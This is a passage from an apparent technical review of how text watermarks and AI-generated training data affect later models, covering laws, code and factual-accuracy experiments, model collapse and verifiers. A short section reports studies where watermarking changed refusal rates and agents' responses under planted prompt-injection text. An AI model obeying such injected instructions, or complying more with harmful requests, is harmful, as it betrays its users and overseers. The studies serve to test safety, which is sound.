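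A mark may no longer be readable by the time a crawler finds the text. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A user could easily change that many while tidying up an answer before posting it.

#### Open-weight models and other countries

Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to models on their own. The Commission encourages developers who release only a model to build in some form of marking, but does not require it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run the sampling software themselves, so they can omit the watermark.

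An open licence does not exempt a finished system from the marking requirement, so a company that turns a downloaded model into a chatbot and offers it in the EU must mark the chatbot's output. If the company uses the same model in-house to produce training data, it is in much the same legal position as a laboratory using its own unreleased model, and it has no outside supplier who might have switched the watermark on.

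Other jurisdictions add few requirements for marking text. Barnes & Thornburg says California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, but Edwards describes it as covering text too. China began requiring watermarks on AI output in 2023, according to the technology site TechYes (2024), which does not specify what kind of mark text must carry.

### How much marked text reaches each route

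Nobody appears to have measured what share of any training set is watermarked. For public web text the share is probably small, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that pages written since August 2026 make up a tenth of a crawl, that models wrote a third of the text on those pages, and that a third of this AI text came from services that mark their output. Watermarked text from those pages would then make up about 1% of the crawl, and older Gemini text would add a little. Providers use different keys, so this 1% would contain several unrelated patterns. The share should rise as new pages accumulate, unless more of the web's AI text comes from open-weight models.

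Deliberately made synthetic data could be entirely marked or entirely unmarked, because a developer can take all of it from one source. The table therefore lists data from a company's own model separately from data from another company's model.

| Route | Likely to carry a watermark? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public web text | A small share | Claude and Gemini's consumer products mark their text, but human writing, most older AI text, open-weight output and most ChatGPT text from outside the EU have no mark |
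| 2. Synthetic data from the company's own model | Unknown | The law probably does not require a mark, the company controls the sampler, and no leading company appears to have stated its practice |
| 2. Synthetic data from another company's model | Depends on the source | Claude's API marks text by default, OpenAI's does so only on request, and users of open-weight models decide for themselves |
| 3. The model's own scored attempts | Probably not | Work on an unreleased model is exempt, and a shared key would make the attempts more alike |
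| 4. Research work | Weakly in code, possibly in reports | Source code is exempt and leaves few free choices of wording, while reports may carry a mark if staff use the standard public products |

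## Whether a watermark makes AI research work worse

On route 4, the results of an earlier model's work affect its successor, so a watermark matters there only if it makes that work better or worse. When Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026, many users assumed it would make everything Claude wrote slightly worse, especially code.

### Gruber's objection and the reply

The technology writer John Gruber made the general objection to watermarks in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should pick the best word every time. He concluded that a watermark must make text worse "by definition", because it sometimes has to make a worse word more likely and the best word less likely.

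Mowshowitz replied that Gruber's argument would be true if a model always gave the same answer to the same question, but models already choose at random. A non-distortionary watermark changes only the source of that randomness. An ordinary sampler also picks the second-best word some of the time, so the argument applies equally to sampling without a watermark. It also applies to watermarks that use green and red lists, which change the model's probabilities. Anthropic says its own method does not change them.

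Mowshowitz concluded that the watermark has "no practical impact on outputs", but the mathematics doesn't prove that. The single key a provider uses could still make a particular model worse at a particular kind of work, and only a test can show whether it does.

Both sides cite Google's live test, in which Dathathri and colleagues compared user ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber objected that nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. This criticism is fair and applies even more to research, where the person rating an answer may not yet know that the code has a bug. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the test itself and published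 only totals.

### Prose and code with and without the mark

Nemecek and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the public version of SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary form. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it but from the same random seed, and once without it from a different seed. The seed is the number that starts the sampler's ordinary random draws and is unrelated to the watermark's key. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much a model's output varies without a watermark, as when a user asks for another version.

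Before the runs, the researchers decided how much the marked and unmarked answers could differ and still count as equivalent. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, could differ by at most 5%. A separate model that compared the answers blind had to choose the marked one between 45% and 55% of the time.

Both models stayed well within these limits. Perplexity fell by 0.3% on each, while changing only the random seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. The judge preferred the marked answer 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. Marked and unmarked answers were about as close in meaning as two unmarked ones. The watermark therefore had no measurable effect on prose beyond that of a new random seed.

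For code, the models wrote ten programs for each of 364 problems, and the researchers counted how many passed the tests. On Gemma, 61.8% passed with the watermark and 61.4% without it, a difference no larger than changing the seed alone produced. On Llama, 60.7% passed with the watermark and 63.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval for this 3.1-point drop excludes zero and extends just past the five-point limit. Changing the seed caused no similar change.

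Llama's loss is puzzling, because a non-distortionary watermark should leave the expected pass rate unchanged when averaged over keys. The key used in the test may have happened to favour Llama's worse options at a few common points in a program, which would lower the pass rate. Some other keys would raise it. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, a provider could test several keys on a set of coding problems and deploy one that doesn't lower the pass rate.

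A green-list watermark does more harm. Nemecek and colleagues cite *Who Wrote This Code?*, a 2024 study by Lee, Hong and colleagues, which found that such a watermark makes programs fail their tests more often when it acts on every token. Restricting it to tokens where the model has a real choice reversed most of the drop in the pass rate. SynthID-Text needs no such rule because it cannot change a token when the model is certain. In the 2026 experiment, between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

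### One checked attempt, or ten unchecked steps

If Llama's loss is real, its importance depends on whether anything catches the failures. Suppose the model writes a function, a test rejects it if it is wrong, and the model tries again until it passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. Without the watermark that is

1 / 0.638 ≈ 1.57,

and with it

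1 / 0.607 ≈ 1.65.

The laboratory has to run about 5% more attempts, but the finished code is as good as before. This calculation assumes that the test is never wrong, that all problems are equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the last. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, so a 5% increase in one part of the work is small by comparison.

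Now suppose that a piece of research needs ten steps in a row to be right and nobody checks any of them. The watermark multiplies the chance of finishing correctly by

(0.607 / 0.638)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61,

which is a fall of about 39%. This assumes that the steps are independent, that each is as hard as the average coding problem and that a single error ruins the result.

The 39% fall calls for caution because it is a drop from 1.1% to 0.7%, and no laboratory would rely on a process that succeeds so rarely. Compounding over ten steps also magnifies noise. By the same arithmetic, Gemma's meaningless gain of 0.4 points would raise the chance of finishing by 7%. If Llama's true loss were five points, near the worst end of the interval, its chance would fall by 56%.

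A laboratory would be more likely to leave a model unchecked if the model got 99% of steps right, which would give it a 90% chance of completing ten steps. If the watermark still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points per step, that chance would drop to 66%. But Llama's loss can also be read as a 9% rise in failures, from 36.2 to 39.3 in every hundred. A 9% rise in a failure rate of 1% would leave the chance of completing ten steps at about 90%. This second reading is more plausible for a strong model, because a watermark can change little when the model is nearly certain of each token. No published study has tested this on a frontier model.

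### Figures and names in reports

An agent that miscopies a number from a log into a research report can mislead the people who plan the next experiment. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of copying in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*. They gave three open models short Wikipedia passages and asked 1,000 questions whose answers were in the text, covering numbers, dates, names and descriptions. They compared accuracy with and without six kinds of watermark.

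To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each watermark until its detector caught a set share of marked answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The table gives the net loss of accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, for three of the six watermarks. Results on the other two models were similar.

| Watermark | 50% of marked answers caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
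| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Gumbel scheme | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style tournament | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The errors could be hard to spot. In one answer with a SynthID-style watermark, the legal case *Doe v. Smith* became *Doe v. Smithson*, and the wrong version had lower perplexity than the correct one. Ye and colleagues found that a watermark can change a name or number directly, or change earlier words in ways that weaken the model's attention to the source passage. To separate the two effects, they switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. Attention to the relevant part of the passage still fell, and it fell further when the same question came later in the answer. Beyond about 70 tokens, the accumulated effect of earlier word changes caused more of the green-list watermark's errors than the direct effect did.

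Leaving factual tokens unmarked cut the green list's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and strengthening the model's attention to the source cut it to 0.9. Skipping tokens where the model was nearly certain, which worked for code, did not help here. A model may spread its probability over several dates even though the passage supports only one, so the watermark stays active where a mistake matters.

These losses are probably larger than a deployed watermark would cause. Short factual answers contain few free choices, so a watermark has to be very strong to be detectable in them. At the 90% setting, the green list raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98, a sign of badly damaged text. The losses from the Gumbel and SynthID-style watermarks are harder to explain, since a non-distortionary watermark should leave accuracy unchanged when averaged over keys. The keys used may have happened to lower accuracy,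 or the adjustment for detection may have pushed the schemes beyond their non-distortionary settings.

*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. With two candidates per match, SynthID-Text changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 points, with no consistent direction. On a second exam that included images, one of seven models lost 3.1 points and the others stayed within about a point of their unmarked scores. But the detector missed many of these answers, so the researchers increased the number of candidates per match until it detected about 99% of watermarked answers. This made the watermark distortionary, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.4%.

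Accuracy scores did not capture all of the damage. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the strong setting lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, but the share of answers that reached the right option through flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. The marked text included a "plutonium channel" in place of a potassium channel. Another model did the grading, and a physician who checked 650 of its judgements mostly agreed with it on invented terms but less often on misused ones. A research group that scored only final answers would miss these errors, but someone who later built on the reasoning might notice them.

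### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a watermark that does little harm in a paragraph could do more harm over a long chain of thought. Rieff and colleagues tested this on four open reasoning models with a green-list watermark at three strengths. They marked either the whole output or only the final answer.

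Watermarking all of the output made almost no difference at the weakest setting, but at the strongest it made the output 36% to 69% longer. The models returned several times to facts they had already established. One kept rechecking whether a patient's calcium was normal. Three of the four models lost only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, but Qwen-3.5-27B, the most accurate without a watermark, dropped from 94.6% to 77.1%. When the researchers marked only the final answer, the length hardly changed and no model lost more than about two points.

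If longer reasoning uses 50% more tokens per task, a laboratory can run a third fewer tasks on the same hardware. The evidence for longer reasoning comes from a strong distortionary watermark, though, and there appears to be no comparable published test of a non-distortionary one on long reasoning.

Providers can avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning unmarked, as EU law allows. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) proposes a scheme that does this and varies the strength of the watermark in the answer according to how well each candidate word fits the reasoning. With this scheme, accuracy on mathematics was only 0.67 points higher than with the other watermarks in the comparison.

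### Refusals and tool calls

An AI researcher also has to carry out harmless requests, refuse harmful ones and use its tools correctly. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether watermarks disturb how models handle harmless and harmful requests, and whether they make answers less truthful. They applied a green list and Aaronson's Gumbel scheme to four open models, with further tests on larger ones. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

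Truthfulness fell on all four models, and more under the green list than under the Gumbel scheme. The effect on refusals differed between models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, with refusals rising by 14.2% under the green list and 43.5% under the Gumbel scheme. The test prompts included questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, which an agent that manages training runs routinely needs to do. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, by 7.0% under the green list and 9.1% under the Gumbel scheme, but gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama and Mistral refused harmless requests about as often as before but became less safe.

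The Gumbel scheme had the larger effect on Phi-3-Mini, even though it preserves the model's probabilities when averaged over all keys. Reuse of one key could explain this. Chat software ends every prompt with the same few formatting tokens, and if the watermark computes its first numbers from those tokens, every answer starts with the same numbers. A key that favours "I" over "Sure" as the first word would then push a whole set of answers toward "I can't help with that", while a key that favours "Sure" would push them toward compliance.

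Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four marked answers and keeping the one that scores highest on a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Choosing among four restored truthfulness to the unmarked level or above on every model. It also reduced unsafe answers and needless refusals, and barely affected detection.

Picking the best of several answers compensates for the watermark's damage without repairing it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two answers is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above a typical one, and the best of four about 1.0. Unmarked answers would gain just as much, so a laboratory that already selects this way would still get worse answers with the watermark. Selection also multiplies the computation needed for generation. It does not work with the original Gumbel scheme, which gives the same answer to a prompt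 every time under one key, so the researchers had to put some randomness back and give up the non-distortionary guarantee.

News outlets took up the question in September 2026, in reports such as *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026). The reports were based on *The Provenance Tax*, a study by Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI systems. The study applied non-distortionary SynthID-Text to six models and compared paired runs with and without the watermark. Some runs included prompt injection, which is text planted in the material an agent reads to give it new instructions.

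Lasso found that the watermark changed whether models refused harmful requests and whether agents called the right tools. The size of the effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, the watermark changed more decisions than a change of temperature did. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026), a secondhand account on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 points. Its figures may be unreliable, since it counts seven models where Lasso counts six.

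Lasso points out that changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average score. If a watermark turns ten correct tool calls into errors and ten errors into correct calls, the average stays the same although twenty decisions have changed. This is harmless for research output as a whole, but it is a problem for someone who approved an agent because of particular decisions it made in tests without the watermark. The marked agent may decide differently in those cases. The remedy is to run safety tests with the watermark on, using the deployed key.

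### Many samples under one key

Researchers often ask a model for many attempts at the same problem and keep the best. Watermarking them all with the same key makes the attempts more alike, so the best of a large set can be worse even if the average answer is as good as before.

Suppose a proof can start in two ways that the model finds equally likely, and only one of them works. Without a watermark, the chance that eight attempts all take the wrong start is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Now suppose the watermark uses a one-round tournament with two candidates, and the choice of start depends on a single token that follows the same words in every attempt. For a quarter of keys, the watermark lowers the probability of the right start to 0.25, and the chance that all eight attempts miss it rises to 0.75⁸, or about 10%. For another quarter, it raises the probability to 0.75, and all eight attempts almost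 never miss. For the remaining half, the probability stays at 0.5.

Averaged over keys, each attempt still has a 50% chance of starting correctly, as guaranteed. But the average chance that all eight fail is now about 2.7%, seven times as high as before. Some keys lower the failure rate and others raise it, but the rate was already close to zero, so the decreases are too small to offset the increases. With Aaronson's original scheme and one key, all eight attempts would be identical, so the chance that they all fail would be 50%.

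The same effect makes the 5% penalty calculated for checked work less reliable, because the calculation assumed independent attempts. A model whose first program failed may be more likely than usual to write the same program again. Majority voting among several answers has a similar weakness, since a shared key can produce the same mistake in all of them.

The loss is probably smaller in practice than in this example. The watermark repeats a preference only when the preceding few tokens are the same, so the preferences soon differ between two attempts that start with different sentences. The choice of method also usually depends on many tokens, and the key may favour some that lead to one method and some that lead to the other. The risk is greatest near the start of an answer and in short or formulaic answers. Wu and colleagues measured the drift in a model's average answers under a fixed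 key, but this does not show how many fewer problems a search would solve.

A laboratory that controls its own sampler can switch off the watermark for a large search or change the key between attempts. A customer using Claude through the API can do neither, but can prompt Claude to start each attempt with a different approach.

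## When generated data makes later models worse, and when it does not

Even without a watermark, a model's output contains its mistakes and leaves out some of what the model learned. On routes 1 to 3, a successor trains on that output, so each generation could repeat the last one's faults and add new ones. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much human data stays in the training set and whether anything checks the generated data before training.

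### How rare items disappear

Suppose 100 forum answers explain how to stop a training program from running out of memory, and one of them recommends an unusual fix. A model trained on these answers learns the frequencies exactly, so it recommends that fix 1% of the time. It then writes 100 new answers, and the next model trains on only those.

The chance that none of the new answers mentions the fix is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the second model gives the fix a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. If the fix appears twice, the second model recommends it 2% of the time. The fix's average share stays at 1%, but the chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

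The shares of the common answers also drift, until one answer fills the whole dataset. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that this process always ends with a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share. They distinguish early model collapse, in which rare items disappear, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

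Larger samples slow the loss. Among 10,000 generated answers, the fix would appear about 100 times and would almost never disappear in one generation. But an item with a share of 1 in 10,000 would be as likely to disappear as the fix was in the smaller sample.

The usual ways of generating text can speed up the loss of rare items. Many of them favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model's output would contain too many common items (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025, *FORTIFAI*). If this reduces a rare item's expected share by 10% per generation, ten generations would cut it to about 35% of its original value, even without bad luck in sampling.

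### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, tiny by current standards. Fine-tuning it on a collection of Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

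They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The next model trained on these continuations, which made up a dataset the same size as the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

In one version, later generations saw none of the original text, and perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, and performance fell only slightly. The second version also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the difference may not be due only to the original text. The forum example shows why a little real data helps so much. If every generation sees a random tenth of the original answers, the lost fix has a 10% chance of returning each time, so it is not lost permanently.

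Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was very likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Discouraging repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

Even the models that saw no original text kept part of what they had learned. Their perplexity rose to between 54 and 62, still far better than the 115 before fine-tuning. The design also favoured collapse, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of sampling. They then trained the next model on that output without checking it.

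Few developers would throw away all their real data. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reviews what developers have published about the training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. The evidence suggests that developers reuse old datasets and add newly collected text, though they have mostly stopped publishing such details for models released after 2023.

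### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it, the error stays below a fixed limit, however many generations of models follow.

Suppose each model estimates a single number, such as the average length of a forum answer, from a batch of samples. The first model's estimate has variance V, which measures its typical squared error. If the second model trains only on a batch generated by the first, its estimate contains the first model's error plus its own, so its variance is 2V. If each later model likewise trains only on its predecessor's output, the variance after t generations is tV, which grows without limit.

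Now suppose every batch stays in the training set. The tenth model averages ten batches, so the random error in the newest one has a weight of only one tenth and adds V/100. After t generations the variance is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V. After ten generations it is 1.55V, compared with 10V when each batch replaces the last. Vu and colleagues cite a later paper that extends the same limit to a much wider range of models.

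This limit is only partly reassuring, because it compares the tenth model with the first. If people had written all ten batches, the variance would have fallen to V/10. With nine generated batches, the variance instead rose modestly above V, leaving it about fifteen times as high as with human data alone.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows when a fixed share of that set is synthetic. In their mathematical model, a synthetic share as small as 1% can stop further data from helping. Larger models do not reliably solve the problem and can make it worse.

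A dataset that is 1% generated samples can still give a worse estimate. If the average of the generated samples is off by one standard deviation of the data, the combined average is off by 0.01 standard deviations, however large the dataset. With 10,000 samples, the random error is also about 0.01 standard deviations, and beyond that point more data hardly helps.

The two results rest on different assumptions and different definitions of collapse. In the accumulation example, each generator's errors are random, so keeping the old batches dilutes them. In the 1% example, the generator has a fixed bias, which averaging doesn't remove. The amount of real data stays the same in the first example but grows along with the synthetic data in the second. Both results assume that the developer mixes all the data together without checking it. A developer who could recognise generated pages, for instance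 by a watermark, could leave them out or give them less weight.

Strong collapse can also have only a small effect. An error of 0.01 standard deviations matters only to someone who has already reduced every other error to that level. Frontier developers may be in that position, because they spend enormous sums on small improvements, but their models would still work.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a situation closer to a web that is filling with AI text. At each stage, their model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. They also found that a fine-tuned model predicts text it generated itself with unusually high confidence. When they skipped the tokens a model already predicted with high confidence,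 it could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it got worse. These were small models, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how many generations a frontier developer could train before collapse.

### Models that train on each other's output

On the web, a model's output mixes with text from its competitors. Vu and colleagues simulated this with two copies of the same small model. Both trained on a public collection of books. One also trained on a private set of science questions, and the other on a private set of school mathematics problems. In each later generation, both trained on a mixture of their original data and new text from the two models.

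The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B after fifteen generations. The figures are loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model and test | At the start | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
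| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half of the training data was generated, each model stayed almost as good at its own subject and became much better at the other's. The science model's perplexity on mathematics fell from about 7.4 to 4.1. It had never been trained on the private mathematics problems, but it picked up some of what the mathematics model had learned from them through that model's output. When all of the training data was generated, the mathematics model lost much of its advantage in mathematics.

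A web crawl would probably bring smaller gains. The models generated their text from prompts in the private datasets, so the new data closely matched the tests. The half of the mixture that was real data also never shrank.

The exchange made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' answers were, on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was generated, but fell to 0.70 when none was. On mathematics prompts, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with half generated data and fell to 0.79 with none. If competing companies' models become more similar in this way, the models may also start to make the same mistakes.

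### Keeping only the output that passes a check

On route 3, and often on route 2, a verifier checks the model's answers before the next model learns from them.

Suppose a model solves programming problems in 30% of its attempts. If its successor trained on all of those attempts, 70% of the examples would be wrong. A test that passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones would keep 285 correct and 70 faulty programs out of 1,000 attempts, so about 80% of the remaining examples would be right. The successor would then learn from better work than the first model usually produces.

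Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analyse how good a verifier has to be in *Beyond Model Collapse*. In their simplest case, every example has one of two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right one and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The right labels outnumber the wrong ones after checking if

(1 − p)φ > pψ.

With enough data, a simple classifier learns the correct rule if this condition holds and the wrong one otherwise. For the programming test, φ is 0.95 and ψ is 0.10, so the condition holds as long as fewer than about 90% of the attempts are wrong. A mediocre verifier can therefore make a poor generator's output usable for training. Real programs can be wrong in many ways, so scattered errors may do less harm than the formula implies, but one error repeated throughout the data may do more.

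The essayist Gwern Branwen defends training on older models' output more generally in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. One argument is that selection adds information. If a person picks the best of 1,024 answers, the choice can add as many as 10 bits that the model did not supply. A comment that points out a mistake can be worth more than the answer it corrects.

Branwen also argues that generated text can store the results of computation. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so strictly speaking, a chess program's games contain no new information. But finding those moves takes a long search, and a language model that trains on the games can learn to play well without searching. Similarly, when a reasoning model tries many approaches before finding one that works, its successor can learn from the successful attempt and move on to harder problems.

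Old model output may preserve data that no longer exists elsewhere. According to Branwen, OpenAI deleted GPT-3's original training data, so text from GPT-3 may reflect books that later models never saw.

Branwen considers the model collapse results irrelevant to real training because no developer discards all its real data. That is a good reply to the harsher version of the OPT-125m experiment, but not to *Strong Model Collapse*, where 99% of the data can be real. The argument from selection answers *Strong Model Collapse* better, because the paper's mathematics assumes that nobody selects the data.

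### Where verifiers fail

A test catches only the faults it checks for. In the memory problem, a function that silently drops one training example in a thousand would pass a test that measures only memory use. Reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to write similar functions. More attempts would not help, because the test would miss this fault every time.

Verifiers also become less useful on harder problems, which the model rarely solves but has the most to learn from. If the model solves only 2% of a harder set, then out of 1,000 attempts the same programming test passes 19 correct programs and 98 faulty ones, so only 16% of the programs that pass are correct.

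Even a perfect verifier can reduce variety. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one, and gets 90 of the easy attempts right but only 1 of the hard ones. A developer who keeps every correct answer has 90 examples of the easy problem for each example of the hard one, so the hard problem becomes rare and may vanish in a later generation. The developer can prevent this by making more attempts at hard problems and limiting the number of easy answers, but the extra attempts require more computing power.

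Much research has no automatic check. No test can establish whether an experiment was worth running or whether a report includes the most important result in the data. Developers can ask another model to judge, but its judgment may be unreliable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

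A judge with that preference can be worse than no judge. Suppose it keeps 40% of good reports and 60% of bad ones, because the bad ones sound more like its own writing. If half the reports were good, only 40% of those it keeps are good. Epoch AI did not train models on the selected work, so nobody knows how much damage this would do. A judge from another company might be less biased, and Branwen argues that several different models make better judges because they share fewer blind spots. But this advantage would shrink if models grow more alike by training on each other's output.

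People can still review such work, but human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Keeping real data in the training set does not stop a bad report from misleading researchers on route 4.

### The evidence from pretraining loss

Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. If this text were ruining new models, the damage should be visible in pretraining results. Companies rarely publish the relevant figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use them to agree on shared safety standards.

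In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted the same set of OpenAI's own code before any reinforcement learning. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity on the code fell by about 2% a year before the change and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

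Anthropic's models have also improved on this measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots the company's pretraining loss, which falls over time.

These results are strong evidence against a general collapse at either company so far. They do not show that synthetic data caused the improvement, because they do not separate its effect from the effects of larger models, better training methods and better human data.

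LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, ordinary human research and delayed use of computing power could explain most of the jump. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

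The same explanation applies to the years of slow progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress resumed in 2026 while AI text was still on the web, which is evidence against blaming the slowdown on model collapse. Mowshowitz cautions that the exact size of the jump is uncertain, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the scores, and because the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

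The test set could also favor models trained on the output of earlier models. If AI wrote some of the test code, a successor trained on similar output would predict that code more easily, and part of the fall in loss would reflect familiarity with AI-written code.

Average loss is also a poor detector of early collapse. Suppose an item accounts for one token in a million, and a model's probability for it falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The model has practically forgotten the item, but its average loss rises by only 0.000007. A year's improvement of 0.156 would outweigh the increases from thousands of forgotten items. A developer would have to test the model directly on rare facts and unusual methods to find them.

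Other evidence shows that the choice of training data matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The data improved because developers collected more of the web and filtered it better, for example with classifiers that predict which pages will help a model. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they suspect that large models can tolerate more low-quality text than small ones, which is a more optimistic view than that of *Strong Model Collapse*.

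The clearest sign that generated data can help comes from capability gains that pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the method behind route 3.

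Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Both comparisons include every improvement made after pretraining, so they cannot isolate the contribution of the model's own attempts. But reinforcement learning depends on such attempts, and the models that used it became more capable.

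## What a model learns from watermarked text

When one model (the student) trains on watermarked text from another (the teacher), it learns to predict the teacher's word choices, some of which the watermark influenced. The student may therefore pick up part of the watermark. Detecting that trace doesn't show that the student performs worse, because a test that scores hundreds of thousands of predictions can find a trace much too faint to affect the student's abilities. A watermark can also damage a student without leaving a clear trace.

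### How a harmless mark turns into a bias

Suppose a teacher model has written "To save memory you" and is equally likely to continue with "can" or "could". In a one-round tournament, the provider's key might raise the probability of "can" to 0.75. Either word is fine, so the change doesn't make any single answer worse. But if the phrase occurs 400 times in the student's training data, about 300 of the examples continue with "can". Training pulls the student's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data, so its probability of "can" moves toward 0.75, even though it has no access to the key and its own sampler applies no watermark.

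The same key may favour "could", or neither word, after "to save money you". These biases nearly cancel over 1,000 equally common contexts, so the overall share of "can" typically stays within about 0.6 percentage points of 50%. The student can learn thousands of small preferences for particular phrases while its overall word frequencies barely change.

A student model that cannot memorise each context separately learns the average over contexts. With a non-distortionary watermark, that average is close to the teacher's original probabilities, so the student learns roughly what it would have learned from unmarked text. A distortionary green list changes the average because it boosts many words to which the teacher gave low probability. The student can learn to use unlikely words more often without learning which ones the key favours.

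### Radioactivity and the test for it

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) named this kind of trace "radioactivity" and formally defined it in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They borrowed the term from earlier work on marked images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

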